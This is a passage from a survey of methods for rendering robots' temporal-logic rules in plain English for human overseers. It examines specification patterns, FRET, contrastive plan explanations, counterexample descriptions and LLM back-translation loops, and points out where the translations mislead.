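The sentences are much easier to read than the formulas, but readers can easily miss how one sentence differs from another. Under the global rule, one permission lasts for the rest of the run, however often the robot goes in. The "between" rule requires a new permission for each trip, but only if the robot returns, so a robot that enters without permission and never goes back to its dock satisfies it. The "after–until" rule also covers trips from which the robot never returns.

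Dwyer and colleagues' scopes also include their first moment and exclude their last. The lift in their example may therefore arrive a third time if its doors open in the same step.

The library itself contains a small error. Dwyer and colleagues note that in the precedence pattern the first event must come strictly before the second. Their global formula enforces this, but the other two formulas in the table also accept a permission that comes in the same step as the entry. Everyone who uses the library inherits the error, although a single correction would fix it for all of them.

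Konrad and Cheng (2005) added patterns with time limits, drawn from industrial embedded systems, and a structured English grammar that gives each pattern a fixed sentence. In that grammar the delivery rule reads, "Globally, it is always the case that if a pickup holds, then a delivery holds after at most 120 seconds." Published examples often read better because someone has edited them. The template for *Bounded Response*, a pattern from another collection, is that "whenever" one thing holds, another is true within a set number of time units. Its worked example describes a machine that "starts assuming" there is a malfunction, a phrase the template alone would not supply.

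### How much the patterns cover

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources to test whether eight patterns were enough, and matched 511 of them (92%) to a pattern. Response, universality and absence made up 80% of the sample, and about the same share had global scope. The sample is slightly biased towards the patterns, because people connected with the project wrote 139 of the specifications after the patterns existed, and all of those matched. Without them, the match rate is 89%.

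Two later studies began with ordinary English requirements from vehicle makers. In *Applying Restricted English Grammar on Automotive Requirements*, Post, Menzel and Podelski report that an engineer tried to restate 245 requirements from five Bosch projects in Konrad and Cheng's grammar. Thirty-nine did not fit. Of these, 25 stated that something must be possible, such as starting the engine when the gear is in park, and three new patterns covered them. Of the other 14, five described the product's appearance, one concerned the whole car, and eight were too unclear to formalise.

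*Reassessing the Pattern-Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain* (Filipovikj, Nyberg and Rodriguez-Navas, 2014) examines 100 unfiltered requirements from the truck maker Scania. Seventy fitted a pattern, 24 defined data instead of behaviour, and the other six did not fit one.

So a small set of sentences covers most of what engineers ask for, at least in these industries. But a requirement counted as covered once the researchers had found a suitable pattern, and they couldn't always tell which one was right. One Scania requirement is that when the signal for the parking brake has the status "Error" or "Not Available", the system shall use the replacement value "Not Set". Filipovikj and colleagues found that two patterns seemed to fit:

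- If the signal shows an error, it is eventually "Not Set".
- After the signal shows an error, it is always "Not Set".

They describe the two as similar but not equivalent. The first lets the truck keep using the faulty value indefinitely. The second requires the signal to be "Not Set" at the moment when it is "Error", because the formula's scope includes that first moment. A signal has only one value at a time, so the formula can hold only if the error never occurs, which the word "after" does not suggest.

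These studies offer little evidence on whether readers understand such sentences. Post and colleagues showed some of the sentences to Bosch engineers, asked what they meant, and concluded that the sentences were easy to understand, but they call this an initial informal survey and give no figures. Dwyer and colleagues wrote that only experiments with human subjects could settle whether patterns help people learn the notation or make fewer mistakes.

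### FRET and its fixed meanings

NASA's Ames Research Center developed the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, which lets engineers write the sentence in a strict form. Its language, FRETISH, has fields for the scope, the condition, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) added an optional field for probability. The choices of scope, condition, probability and timing select one of 560 templates, up from 160 in the older version. Each template has a stored formula, and FRET inserts the engineer's atomic propositions into it.

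Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET for a robot that helps people to dress. One of their requirements reads

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

and, with shorter names, FRET turns it into

G((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped) ∧ (lost → stopped)

In FRETISH, "upon" refers to the moment when a condition becomes true, so the formula requires the robot to be still only at the first step of each loss of tracking. The robot may move again at the next step, even if it still can't track the person whose arm is in the sleeve. With "whenever", the formula would have been G(lost → stopped), which requires the robot to stay still as long as tracking is lost. Chakraborty and colleagues may intend motion_stopped to mean a lasting stop, but the formula does not require one. A specialist in robot dressing and a specialist in FRET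 both checked every sentence in the set.

Other ordinary words have special meanings. "If" and "when" are synonyms of "upon", so they also refer only to the moment of change. A sentence that states no timing means "eventually", so "the robot shall satisfy door_closed" lets the door stay open for any length of time first. An industrial partner of Mavridou and colleagues liked the tool but warned that conditions and modes require an understanding that "goes beyond the immediate natural intuition of a novice user".

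FRET's developers have tried to deal with this by supplementing the sentence with a simulator and explanations in words and diagrams, because temporal requirements are full of subtleties (*Monitoring ROS2*, 2022). According to *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?* (2022), the diagram marks a requirement's scope (the period in which it applies) and the conditions that trigger and end it. An overseer who looked at the diagram for "upon" would have a better chance of noticing the moving robot than one who read only the sentence.

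The formulas behind the templates have been checked more systematically than the 1999 patterns. Mavridou and colleagues generated random models, used a separate program to work out whether each requirement should hold on them, and compared its answers with a model checker's results for the formula. This exposed an error in the template for requirements that apply while the system is in some mode. The early version imposed no constraint if the mode never ended, the same gap as in the hospital robot's "between" rule. The researchers, who have long experience with formal logic, write that a reader could easily have missed the error.

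FRET could express 334 of 391 requirements, or about 85%, taken from publications, public collections and an aviation company. In 44 of the 57 failures, the obstacle was a nested temporal operator or a time bound that FRET does not support. For example, a time window must start at zero, so FRET cannot express "between 0.5 and 2 time units from now". According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), FRET also lacks first-order temporal logic, so it has no general way to state a rule about every object of some kind.

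Fitting requirements to a fixed form can also remove part of what people meant. Chakraborty and colleagues started with 146 requirements and ended with 117 different sentences, mostly because several requirements described the same behaviour. But two distinct requirements also became the same sentence in FRETISH: the robot must listen for the user's speech while it is talking, and it must stop talking when the user speaks. The FRETISH sentence covers only what happens once the robot has detected speech, so a robot that never listens would satisfy it. The researchers also had to choose numbers for vague words, so in one requirement "timely" became 30 seconds. They conclude that a valid formal requirement is not necessarily correct.

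All these tools work best when a person writes the sentence first and software derives the formula. A learned rule starts as a formula, but it may still match a known pattern even if it looks different, and a program can check this by testing whether the two LTL formulas are equivalent. For example, Ghosh and Neider's confusing rule about the letters a, b and c means "every a leads to a b, with no other a in between". Dwyer and colleagues found 41 rules of that general kind, in which one thing must follow another and something else must not come between them. When no pattern matches, the translator has to build the sentence itself.

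### Building a sentence for the shoplifting rule

Kasenberg and colleagues wrote an algorithm for doing this with a limited class of rules. Their robot goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has a rule against stealing and a weaker rule about bringing things home. In their language, which adds objects to LTL, the rule against stealing is

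⟨o⟩.G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

The brackets around o mark it as a "costly" variable, which means that the robot counts the objects for which it breaks the rule and tries to keep that number low. The algorithm then proceeds like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the costly variable as "every object" | ∀o.G¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)) |
| Move the negation to the front | ¬∃o.F(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o)) |
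| Turn the three conditions into a clause | ¬∃o. "I eventually leave the store while holding o which I have not bought" |
| Replace the variable with ordinary words | ¬ "I eventually leave the store while holding any thing which I have not bought" |
| Drop "eventually" and negate the verb | "I do not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought" |

(In the second step the paper's figure writes ∃t but leaves o inside the formula, evidently by mistake.)

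The negation can be moved to the front by logic. If it is always true of every object that something doesn't happen, then there is no object for which it ever happens. The single "not" at the front can then be attached to the main verb.

Most of the translation happens in the third step, where the program sorts the conditions, putting those without a "not" ahead of the others and actions ahead of states. "Leave" comes first and becomes the main verb, and "holding" becomes a "while" phrase. The remaining condition on the held object, ¬bought(o), becomes the "which" clause. A different order might have put the holding or the buying first, or produced two negatives. When the robot lists its rules, it says "must not" instead of "do not". Kasenberg and colleagues designed the sentences for answering questions, and people in their study found these answers easier to understand than the literal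 ones.

The method accepts only rules that apply one G or one F to a simple conjunction, which may be negated and must contain no temporal operators. Only one variable may range over objects, and someone must supply an English phrase for every condition. The delivery rule does not qualify because it has a deadline and an F inside a G. Of Bögli and colleagues' 89 requirements, 32 needed only a single "always", 39 needed more of LTL, 15 needed time bounds and three referred to signal rates. Kasenberg and colleagues expect to extend the method but doubt that every formula in their language has a coherent English version.

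### "As many as possible" becomes "everything"

Kasenberg and colleagues explain the robot's second rule, ⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o)), as leaving the store while holding as many objects as possible, but the robot says that it must leave "while holding everything". The meaning changes because the first step of the algorithm replaces the counting of violations with "every object". The researchers considered using "as little as possible" for costly variables, but rejected it because it would make the sentences "needlessly complex".

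The method works the same way for every rule and produces plain sentences. The simplification also does little harm as long as the robot can obey a rule completely. A robot that can afford both items and carry them out together will do so under either version of the rule.

The English version and the actual rule rank the robot's options differently when it can't have everything, as in the test. Taken literally, the English gives the robot a duty to leave with everything. If the money covers only one item, that duty is already lost, so buying the glasses is no better than buying nothing. The actual rule counts one violation for leaving with the glasses and two for leaving empty-handed, so the robot buys one item, which an overseer could not work out from the English alone.

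"Everything" also suggests a single trip. The formula requires only that, for each object, the robot at some point leaves while holding it, so a robot that could go back into the shop might take the glasses first and the watch later. The translation has changed "for each thing, at some time" into "at some time, with all the things". The shoplifting rule doesn't have this problem because the order of "for each thing" and "always" doesn't affect the meaning.

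Exact wording also probably doesn't have to be complex. "I must leave with as many things as I can" is hardly longer than the robot's own sentence. The other rule, stated exactly, would be "I must steal as few things as possible," which is short and clear. It sounds much worse than a promise not to steal, but an overseer would need to know it if a stronger rule ever forced the robot to take something.

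The English translation also omits the ranking of the rules. It uses "must" for both, although the robot would not steal even once to satisfy the weaker rule more fully. A listener learns which rule takes priority only by asking the robot why it left the watch behind.

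## The view that the system should answer questions about its plan

Some researchers focus on questions such as why the shopping robot left the watch behind. They think an overseer needs reasons for particular decisions more than a restatement of the rules. Kasenberg and colleagues hold that a robot must be able to explain both its norms and how they guided its actions.

The reasons are usually given as a contrastive explanation, which answers "why this and not that?" by comparing what the system did with an alternative. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) cites Tim Miller's finding from the social sciences that explanations are contrastive, and sets out an algorithm for producing contrastive explanations.

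### How the shopping robot answers "why?"

The robot could afford either the glasses or the watch, and it bought the glasses. A user now asks "why φ?", where φ is a temporal-logic statement about what the robot did. The program works through four steps:

1. It checks whether φ is true of the actual run. If not, the question has a false premise, and the robot says what really happened.
2. It plans again with "not φ" as its only goal. If no possible run achieves that goal, the robot answers that the alternative was impossible.
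3. Otherwise it plans once more, with all the robot's rules in force and "not φ" ranked above them. This gives the run that follows the rules best among those in which φ is false.
4. It compares this run with the actual one and reports which is better.

Each rule has a priority and a weight. The robot never breaks a higher-priority rule to satisfy lower-priority ones, however many there are. When rules have equal priority, the robot compares their total weights, so a rule with weight 5 beats one with weight 3 but loses to two of them together. The rule against stealing has the higher priority here, so the program compares thefts first and compares the items left behind only if the thefts are equal.

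| Run | Items stolen | Items left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses (actual run) | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Take both, pay for the watch | 1 | 0 |
| Take both, pay for neither | 2 | 0 |

The question "Why didn't you buy anything?" fails at the first step because the robot did buy something, so it replies, "I bought the glasses." "Why didn't you buy everything?" fails at the second step, and the robot replies that this was impossible. When the user asks why it bought the glasses, the program finds the run with the watch, which is equally good, and the robot says it could have avoided buying the glasses without breaking more important rules. The user learns from this that the choice was arbitrary, which no list of rules would have revealed.

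The most informative exchange starts when the user asks why the robot did not leave the store while holding everything. The best run in which it does so involves a single theft, and the robot replies that it would have broken more important rules. The user can then ask how the robot would have done it, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. In its last answer, the robot states that leaving with unpaid glasses ranks as worse than leaving without the watch.

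However, the stock phrases are sometimes wrong. Kasenberg and colleagues use one ending for alternatives that are worse and another for those that are equally good. Suppose a user asks, "Why did you buy something?" The best alternative is to leave with nothing, which is worse only because the robot leaves two items behind instead of one. The robot would still say that the alternative "would have broken more important rules", although it breaks only the weaker rule, one more time than the robot's actual behaviour did. The user would have to ask the follow-up questions to discover this.

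The user's question also has to be translated into a formula, and a small error can change its meaning. In the 2020 paper, the printed formula for the question about leaving with "everything" means "Why did you leave with nothing?" The robot did leave with the glasses, so given that formula, the algorithm should have rejected the premise. The printed answer fits the intended question, so this is probably a misprint, but a parser that made the same mistake would lead the system to answer a different question from the one the user asked.

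For each broken rule, the program also stores the smallest set of facts that proves the violation. If a robot with no money picks up an item and walks out of the store, three facts about the last step are enough: the robot has left the store, is holding the item and has not bought it. The robot's answers do not yet include these facts, although an overseer could use them to check a verdict.

*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) connects the facts that suffice for a verdict with the facts that would have to change to reverse it. Suppose a robot must never cross the epoxy floor but does so at steps 4 and 9. Either crossing proves the violation, but both would have to change to remove it. In general, every minimal set of facts that proves a verdict shares at least one fact with every minimal set that could reverse it, so a program can compute all the sets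 of one kind from all the sets of the other.

### Who chooses the alternative

When a user asks "why φ?", the program takes "not φ" as the alternative and picks the best run that fits it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) argues that users must be able to name the alternative themselves, as in "why A rather than B?", and that answering usually requires a hypothetical plan that contains B but not A. An overseer who asks why the robot bought the glasses may want to know why it didn't buy the watch, save the money or go to another shop, and each of these questions needs a different comparison.

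Later systems let users ask questions about a plan in particular settings. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024) describes a planner that assigns passengers to vehicles. A user can ask why passenger 1 did not get the red vehicle, which is closer, and the program checks whether that assignment would break a hard constraint or be less efficient. The planner limits computation by barely exploring options that look poor at first, so it may have little data on the alternative the user asks about. For "what if?" questions, the program therefore explores that alternative further before answering.

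*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) covers robots that run on behaviour trees, a common way of organising a robot's checks and actions. One of these robots shows people a sequence of symbols and asks them to repeat it from memory. If the robot ends the exercise after a wrong answer, the user might ask why it stopped instead of continuing. The answer gives each reason for stopping, along with a change that would have led the robot to continue.

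### What 89 readers thought of the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues tested their robot's answers in 2019 on 89 people whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read five transcripts of conversations with the robot. There were three kinds of explanation:

- the full answers described above;
- vague answers that the researchers wrote by hand, such as "The alternative was impossible";
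- answers with the same content as the full ones, but with the rules translated literally, as in the garbled sentence about shoplifting.

After each transcript, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood what the robot was trying to communicate ("intelligibility"), whether they understood how it made decisions ("mental model"), and whether they trusted its ability to obey norms in a principled way ("trust").

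The full answers scored highest on intelligibility, mental model and trust. The kind of explanation accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the first two ratings and 12% of the variation in trust. On the first two, the full answers clearly beat both the literal and the vague answers. On trust, they beat the literal answers (p = .004), but their lead over the vague answers was not statistically significant (p = .060). The 2019 paper nevertheless concludes that the full answers did better than both on trust. The 2020 paper corrects this to say that they did better than only one of the other kinds.

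All of these are self-ratings. Participants did not have to predict what the robot would do with more money or a third item on the shelf, so the study cannot distinguish those who understood the robot from those who only felt that they did. A participant could have agreed strongly with "I understand how the robot makes decisions" while mistakenly believing that it must always leave with everything.

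The study also had no group that received only the list of rules. Comparing such a group with those that received answers would test most directly whether answers serve an overseer better than a recital of the rules. Kasenberg and colleagues warn against treating the study as support for the question-answering algorithm, because the versions differed mainly in how they worded the algorithm's results.

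### Why a task cannot be done

The answer "It was impossible for me to buy everything" does not tell the user that the money ran out, which is probably what they want to know. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their program does not look for the reason an alternative is impossible.

Earlier work had concentrated on explaining why a system could not follow its instructions. Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, built a system that takes instructions in ordinary English and either produces a controller guaranteed to follow them or briefly tells the user why none exists. Lignos, Raman and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, extended the system to cover more kinds of failure.

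The program looks for a minimal conflict, a set of requirements that no controller can satisfy together but that becomes achievable if any one part is dropped. In the simplest case, it writes the rules for the first few steps of a run as true-or-false clauses, then adds steps until a solver finds that the clauses can't all be true. The solver also returns a minimal set of clauses that conflict. The program then traces those clauses back to the user's sentences, using a record of the original translation that the researchers call a generation tree.

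One example is a hospital robot with four instructions: don't activate the camera in any restricted area, avoid the lounge, start in the central hall, and always activate the camera. Every room except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen is restricted. The system identifies all four instructions as causes of the conflict. The lounge instruction matters because without it the robot could move from the hall into the lounge and switch the camera on there. A person checking the list by eye might easily miss this.

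The program's English is easy to read because it reuses the user's own words. But if the first translation from English into a formula was wrong, the user sees a familiar sentence attached to a rule that means something else, much as the English about the epoxy floor hid a faulty rule. The generation tree offers some protection because it also contains the system's own paraphrases, such as "Do not go to 'lounge'," but it offers none for a learned rule, which did not start as an English sentence.

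A robot can complete some tasks only if its environment behaves in certain ways. For example, a robot told "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" succeeds until the user walks into the kitchen. Lignos and colleagues found such failures hard to summarise, so they turned them into a game. The user plays the robot, and the program chooses the environment's moves to make the robot fail. When the user attempts a forbidden move, the program displays the instruction that rules it out.

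Their experiment did not test these explanations. Fourteen people gave orders to a simulated robot in a search-and-rescue game, but none of them had to repair a contradictory set of instructions. The system understood 526 of the 559 commands that the researchers analysed, or 94%.

### Counterexamples in words

A model checker can find that a plan breaks a rule even if no user asks about it. It then produces a counterexample, which for a simple safety rule is a single run that breaks the rule. A rule that limits a probability may require several runs. If a warehouse robot may enter the human zone with probability at most 0.3, the counterexample must include enough runs that enter the zone for their combined probability to exceed 0.3.

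Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language*, describe such collections with a single template, "The robot [does something] when [something is true]." Their program searches for the counterexample and its description at the same time. It chooses an action for each location so that the probability of reaching the human zone exceeds the limit, requires a sentence to cover each chosen action, and minimises the number of sentences. In a small example with six locations, it needs four:

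- The robot moves south when north of pick-up area.
- The robot moves east when west of pick-up area.
- The robot moves north when in pick-up area.
- The robot stops when in human zone.

The method scales well. On maps from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 cells, it always produced three sentences and took at most 33 seconds. The counterexample on the largest map involved 99 locations.

Reducing 99 locations to three sentences makes the description less accurate. Feng and colleagues point out that the sentences describe more behaviour than the counterexample contains. For example, "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area" may be true of one cell north of that area and false of another. None of the sentences includes a probability, so a reader cannot work out from them why the risk exceeds 0.3. The researchers did not test the descriptions on readers.

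*A Language for Explaining Counterexamples* (Moreira and Campos, 2024) uses a library of templates that match the form of the broken rule. Its example is a washing machine that must always either have error code 0 or be in its error state. In the counterexample, someone overloads the machine and it enters the error state with code 4. After some laundry is removed, the machine moves on to checking the door. The tool explains that neither condition holds in state 31.3, because the error code is 4 and the machine's state is "beginDoorCheck".

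This shows an engineer where the rule fails. The engineer must still work out the likely cause, which is that the machine left the error state without resetting the code. The result also depends on whoever writes the library. One sample phrase for a violation of this rule describes a run in which the code is not 0 and the machine *is* in the error state. Such a run satisfies the rule, so a template that used the phrase here would give a false explanation. Moreira and Campos plan user studies but report none.

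### Questions about a team of robots

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) provide the best evidence that answers can help people judge a plan, in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*. They study teams of robots that have learned by trial and error and have no written rules. A user proposes an order of tasks, such as robots I and II clearing an obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone. The program turns the proposal into a formula that means "there is a nonzero probability that the first task eventually happens and the second eventually happens after it", then checks the formula against a model built from recorded behaviour.

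If the model contains no such run, the program simulates more behaviour in the most promising direction and checks again. If it still finds none, it takes the first task that fails and looks for the shortest description that distinguishes situations in which the team completed that task from the rest. A template turns that description into an English explanation, for instance that robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. The program then corrects that part of the proposal and continues until it has explained every failure.

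The plain-language explanation is stronger than the evidence supports. When the system states that the team must put out the fire before removing the obstacle, the evidence is only that the team always did so. The fire may block the way, or the robots may have learned to work in that order without needing to. Boggess and colleagues call their explanations correct and complete, but they also write that a finding of infeasibility holds "with high probability", given enough simulation.

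In a test of the explanations, 88 people saw a plan that the robots could carry out, a second plan that the robots could not, and an explanation of why. The participants then judged whether a third plan was feasible. With the full explanations, they answered an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions correctly, compared with 0.6 for an adapted version of an earlier method.

This does test judgement, but the gap is better evidence about missing information than about answering questions. The earlier method explained only the first failure and could overlook the need for cooperation, so people sometimes lacked a fact they needed. In the researchers' sample screen, the third plan fails because robot I tries to rescue the victim without robot III, and only the full explanations mention that it needs this help. Guessing "yes" or "no" would have scored about 2 out of 4, so the partial explanations must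 have misled many people or pushed them towards the third option, "not sure".

### What the answers take for granted

The robot's answer about what would have happened can be wrong if its model of the world is wrong. Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot knows exactly how its surroundings work and that every action has one certain result. If the robot has too high a price for the watch, it can wrongly report that buying both was impossible. If actions can fail, there is no single alternative run to compare with, and the researchers say it is unclear how to explain a bad outcome caused by chance. Computing time also grows exponentially with the number of rules. On their poster for the paper, Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz describe the planner as "impractical for nontrivial domains".

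The method also assumes that the robot followed its rules as well as possible, so the 2019 program has no reply when the alternative would have been better. Suppose a bug makes the robot leave empty-handed, and the user asks why it did not buy the glasses. Replanning would find a better run and so expose the fault, but the program has no stock answer for reporting it. The assumption is even less safe for a robot like the hot-dog maker, whose rule only shaped the rewards it learned from. An answer based on that rule could justify behaviour that the rule did not produce.

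Finally, the overseer has to know what to ask. Someone who assumes the delivery robot carries one parcel at a time has no reason to ask about two until a parcel goes missing. Boggess and colleagues' form of question, whether the team could ever do a certain thing, is more useful in advance because it covers many runs at once, but the user still has to think of what to ask about. A model checker searches without prompting, but only for violations of the rule it is given, so it would not flag a run with two pickups and one delivery, which the two-minute rule allows.

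## The view that language models can translate while users correct them

A language model can turn a user's request into a formula, and the formula back into English, without a fixed list of sentence forms, but it can make mistakes in both directions. Researchers who favour this approach rely on the user to read the English and correct the model until the English matches what the user wants.

### From trained networks to phrase pairs

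In *Towards Explainable Formal Methods* (2022), Cherukuri, Ferrari and Spoletini trained a small neural network to translate LTL into English. They expected a network to simplify and paraphrase more flexibly than a rule-based program, without a complex set of rules to maintain. One of them translated 54 formulas, none with nested temporal operators, and another checked the translations. They then repeated the formulas with different letters to produce 12,192 pairs of formulas and translations, so the test formulas differed from the training formulas only in their letters.

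The translations scored 93.53% on BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation, so the score is weak evidence that they kept the formulas' meaning. For (c ∧ q) U o, the network wrote that *u* has to hold at some moment, perhaps because it confused the operator U with a proposition, and this wrong sentence scored 94%. For (c U q) ∧ (o U q), it left out the second half. Cherukuri and colleagues planned an experiment in which students would pick out the traces that satisfy a formula, with or without the English translation, but the 2022 paper reports no results from it.

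General-purpose language models soon made such special training unnecessary. In *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) gave a model two worked examples and had it translate English into LTL. Their tool also shows which phrase of the request produced each part of the formula. The user can add, delete or edit these pairs and rerun the translation.

One of their test sentences is "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The tool produced G(a → XX b), which requires b exactly two steps after a. The writer meant that b holds now or at the next step. Changing the formula fragment for the second phrase to b ∨ X b fixed the translation, but a user has to know some LTL to make that change, which is why Ye and Yin object to the method.

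Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they thought would be hard for a neural translator. With Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, the tool translated 16 of them (44.4%) correctly on the first attempt. Cosler and colleagues then edited the phrase pairs themselves, for at most three rounds per sentence, which raised the number of correct translations to 31 (86.1%). One of the five sentences still mistranslated was "Once a happened, b won't happen again."

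Each pair can also be accurate without showing what the whole formula requires. In the tool's main example, two grants must not hold at the same time "until it is allowed", and the formula is G(¬(g0 ∧ g1) U a). This formula bans simultaneous grants at every step without permission, even after permission has been given before, and it requires permission to keep recurring forever. Many people would instead expect the ban to end once permission first arrives. Cosler and colleagues count the translation as correct, and the phrase pair they display, which matches "do not hold at the same time" with ¬(g0 ∧ g1), does not show this difference.

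Later models need less help from users on the same sentences. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) combines an open model small enough to run on local machines with software that enforces LTL grammar and looks up similar examples. The system translated 50% of the 36 sentences correctly without any user edits, or 75% when its library contained examples with the same structure as some of the test sentences.

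*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for users to edit logic. Its system uses simple fixed rules to turn the robot's task into English, and the user replies in ordinary words. The robot succeeded on 79% of complex instructions, compared with 38% for language models that planned directly or wrote code, but users made no corrections in these tests.

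One of their own formulas suggests why checking matters. The instruction is to bring a toy to a whiteboard and watch out for another robot. The formula requires the robot to be clear of the other one when it reaches the whiteboard, but not on the way there. (The planner also marks areas to avoid when it plans a route, so the robot may behave better than the formula requires.)

### Why translating back should be easier

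Ye and Yin give the fullest current argument for this approach. They argue that translating a request into logic in one step is not a well-defined task, because the request may have several meanings and may omit something its author wants. If the request omits a time limit, for example, no translator can recover it, however capable.

Ambiguous requests are easy to find. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant at the same step, at the next step or at any later one. In *NeuroSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) discuss an instruction to go first to one place and then to another and stay there, which leaves unclear whether the robot may visit the second place before the first. When they had four language models formalise short requirements averaging nine words, all four produced equivalent formulas in 86.7% of cases. For sections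 of Virginia's driving law, which averaged 273 words, the share was 25%.

Models also make translation errors when the intended meaning is known. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given no examples, correctly translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements. More recent models do better, but *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy still clearly declined as formulas grew. The best of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, recovered about 68% of the formulas from English descriptions. The formulas were randomly generated and had up to 80 parts, so they are not typical of what people ask for.

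Translating a formula into English starts from something that has exactly one meaning. The thresholds, time windows and conditions are all in the formula, and the translator only has to express them. Ye and Yin compare the arrangement to an amplifier with feedback. If the amplifier's own gain is A and the feedback factor is B, the overall gain is

A / (1 + AB)

When AB is large, this is close to 1/B, so the result depends on the feedback and hardly at all on A. They argue that, in the same way, an unreliable translator into logic can give reliable results if the translation back into English is precise. The formula also implies that feedback can't compensate for an amplifier whose own gain is too small, and that the loop doesn't correct an error in B.

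### The loop at work

Ye and Yin's procedure has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model turns the request into an STL formula.
2. **Explain.** A back-translator puts the formula into English.
3. **Check.** The user compares the English with what they want, and accepts it or asks for a revision.
4. **Correct.** If something is wrong, the user describes the problem in ordinary words.
5. **Revise.** The model writes a new formula, using the request and all the corrections so far.

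The loop ends when the user accepts a formula or after ten rounds. The back-translator sees the formula but not the request, and its instructions forbid it to fill gaps or correct mistakes. This is meant to prevent the error Tumova and colleagues made with the epoxy floor, where the English gave the formula's intended meaning instead of its actual one.

The loop repaired the faulty projector-blind formula, F[0,300] blind_closed, in two rounds. Its English translation was "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", and the user replied that the blind must stay closed throughout. The model then changed F to G, and the user accepted the result.

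The same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, never managed a request for a food delivery robot. The request has four parts, with time counted in seconds from 7:00:

| Part of the request | Intended formula |
|---|---|
| Stay still in the room from 7:00 to 7:15 | G[0,900](in_room ∧ speed = 0) |
| Pick up the food between 7:15 and 7:20 | F[900,1200] pickup |
| Deliver it within two minutes of the pickup | G[900,1200](pickup → F[0,120] delivered) |
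| Stay below 2 m/s throughout | G[0,1320](speed < 2) |

The first attempt required only that the robot be still at some moment in the first 15 seconds. The model had used the wrong operator, mixed up minutes and seconds, and left out the other three parts. By the fourth round it had corrected the first part. It then repeated the same formula until the tenth round, even though the English made clear what was missing and the user restated it every time. This is the first of the two ways to fail, in which the translator is too weak to use the feedback. The failure is at least safe, because the loop ends without sending a formula to the planner.

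The other kind of failure occurred with a request about a home battery. Whenever solar generation was greater than household demand, the charging command had to rise to at least 30% within ten seconds. The model wrote a correct formula in the first round, but the back-translator rendered "greater than" as "not equal to". The simulated user objected, the model wrote the same formula again, and this continued for all ten rounds.

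### What the tests measured

Ye and Yin tested seven Qwen models on 500 requests that experts had written about driver assistance, drones, smart homes and automated vehicles for moving goods. Software simulated the user, accepting or rejecting each English version and writing the corrections. Real people took part in a smaller test with 40 requests.

| Model | Correct at first attempt | Accepted by the automated judge | Accepted by real users |
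|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 6.8% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.2% | 76.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 92.5% |

The four strong models' scores therefore rose from 81–89% to 98–99%, with fewer than one correction for every two requests. Ye and Yin call the higher figure "closed-loop accuracy" and define it in their appendix as the share of requests for which the judge accepted some formula within ten rounds, so a wrong formula counts as a success if the judge accepts it.

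Ye and Yin interpret the limit of about 89% at the first attempt as a sign that one-step translation is ill-posed. The choice of requests partly explains this limit. Of the 500 requests, 43 (8.6%) deliberately leave out something that the formula needs, so a translator that got everything else right but guessed none of the missing details would score 91.4%. They warn that this mix of requests does not reflect how often people leave things out in practice.

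The corrections seem to help because of what they contain. On a separate subset, the researchers replaced them with a bare instruction to try again, and they assessed accuracy separately from the judge's decisions. Qwen3.8-27B was 98.0% accurate when the corrections explained the problem and 88.0% accurate with the bare instruction. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy was 76% with explanations and 50% without.

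How far one can trust the acceptances depends on the judge. Three language models compared each request with the English version of the formula and decided by majority vote. On 400 cases that experts had labelled, this panel reached the experts' verdict in 398 (99.5%). The paper's abstract presents this as the rate at which "back-translated explanations" agree with expert judgments, but it measures the panel's decisions to accept or reject. It doesn't show that 99.5% of the English sentences are faithful, or that people who read them would decide as well as the panel. (Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, and *SCP-NL2TL* use similar automatic comparisons.)

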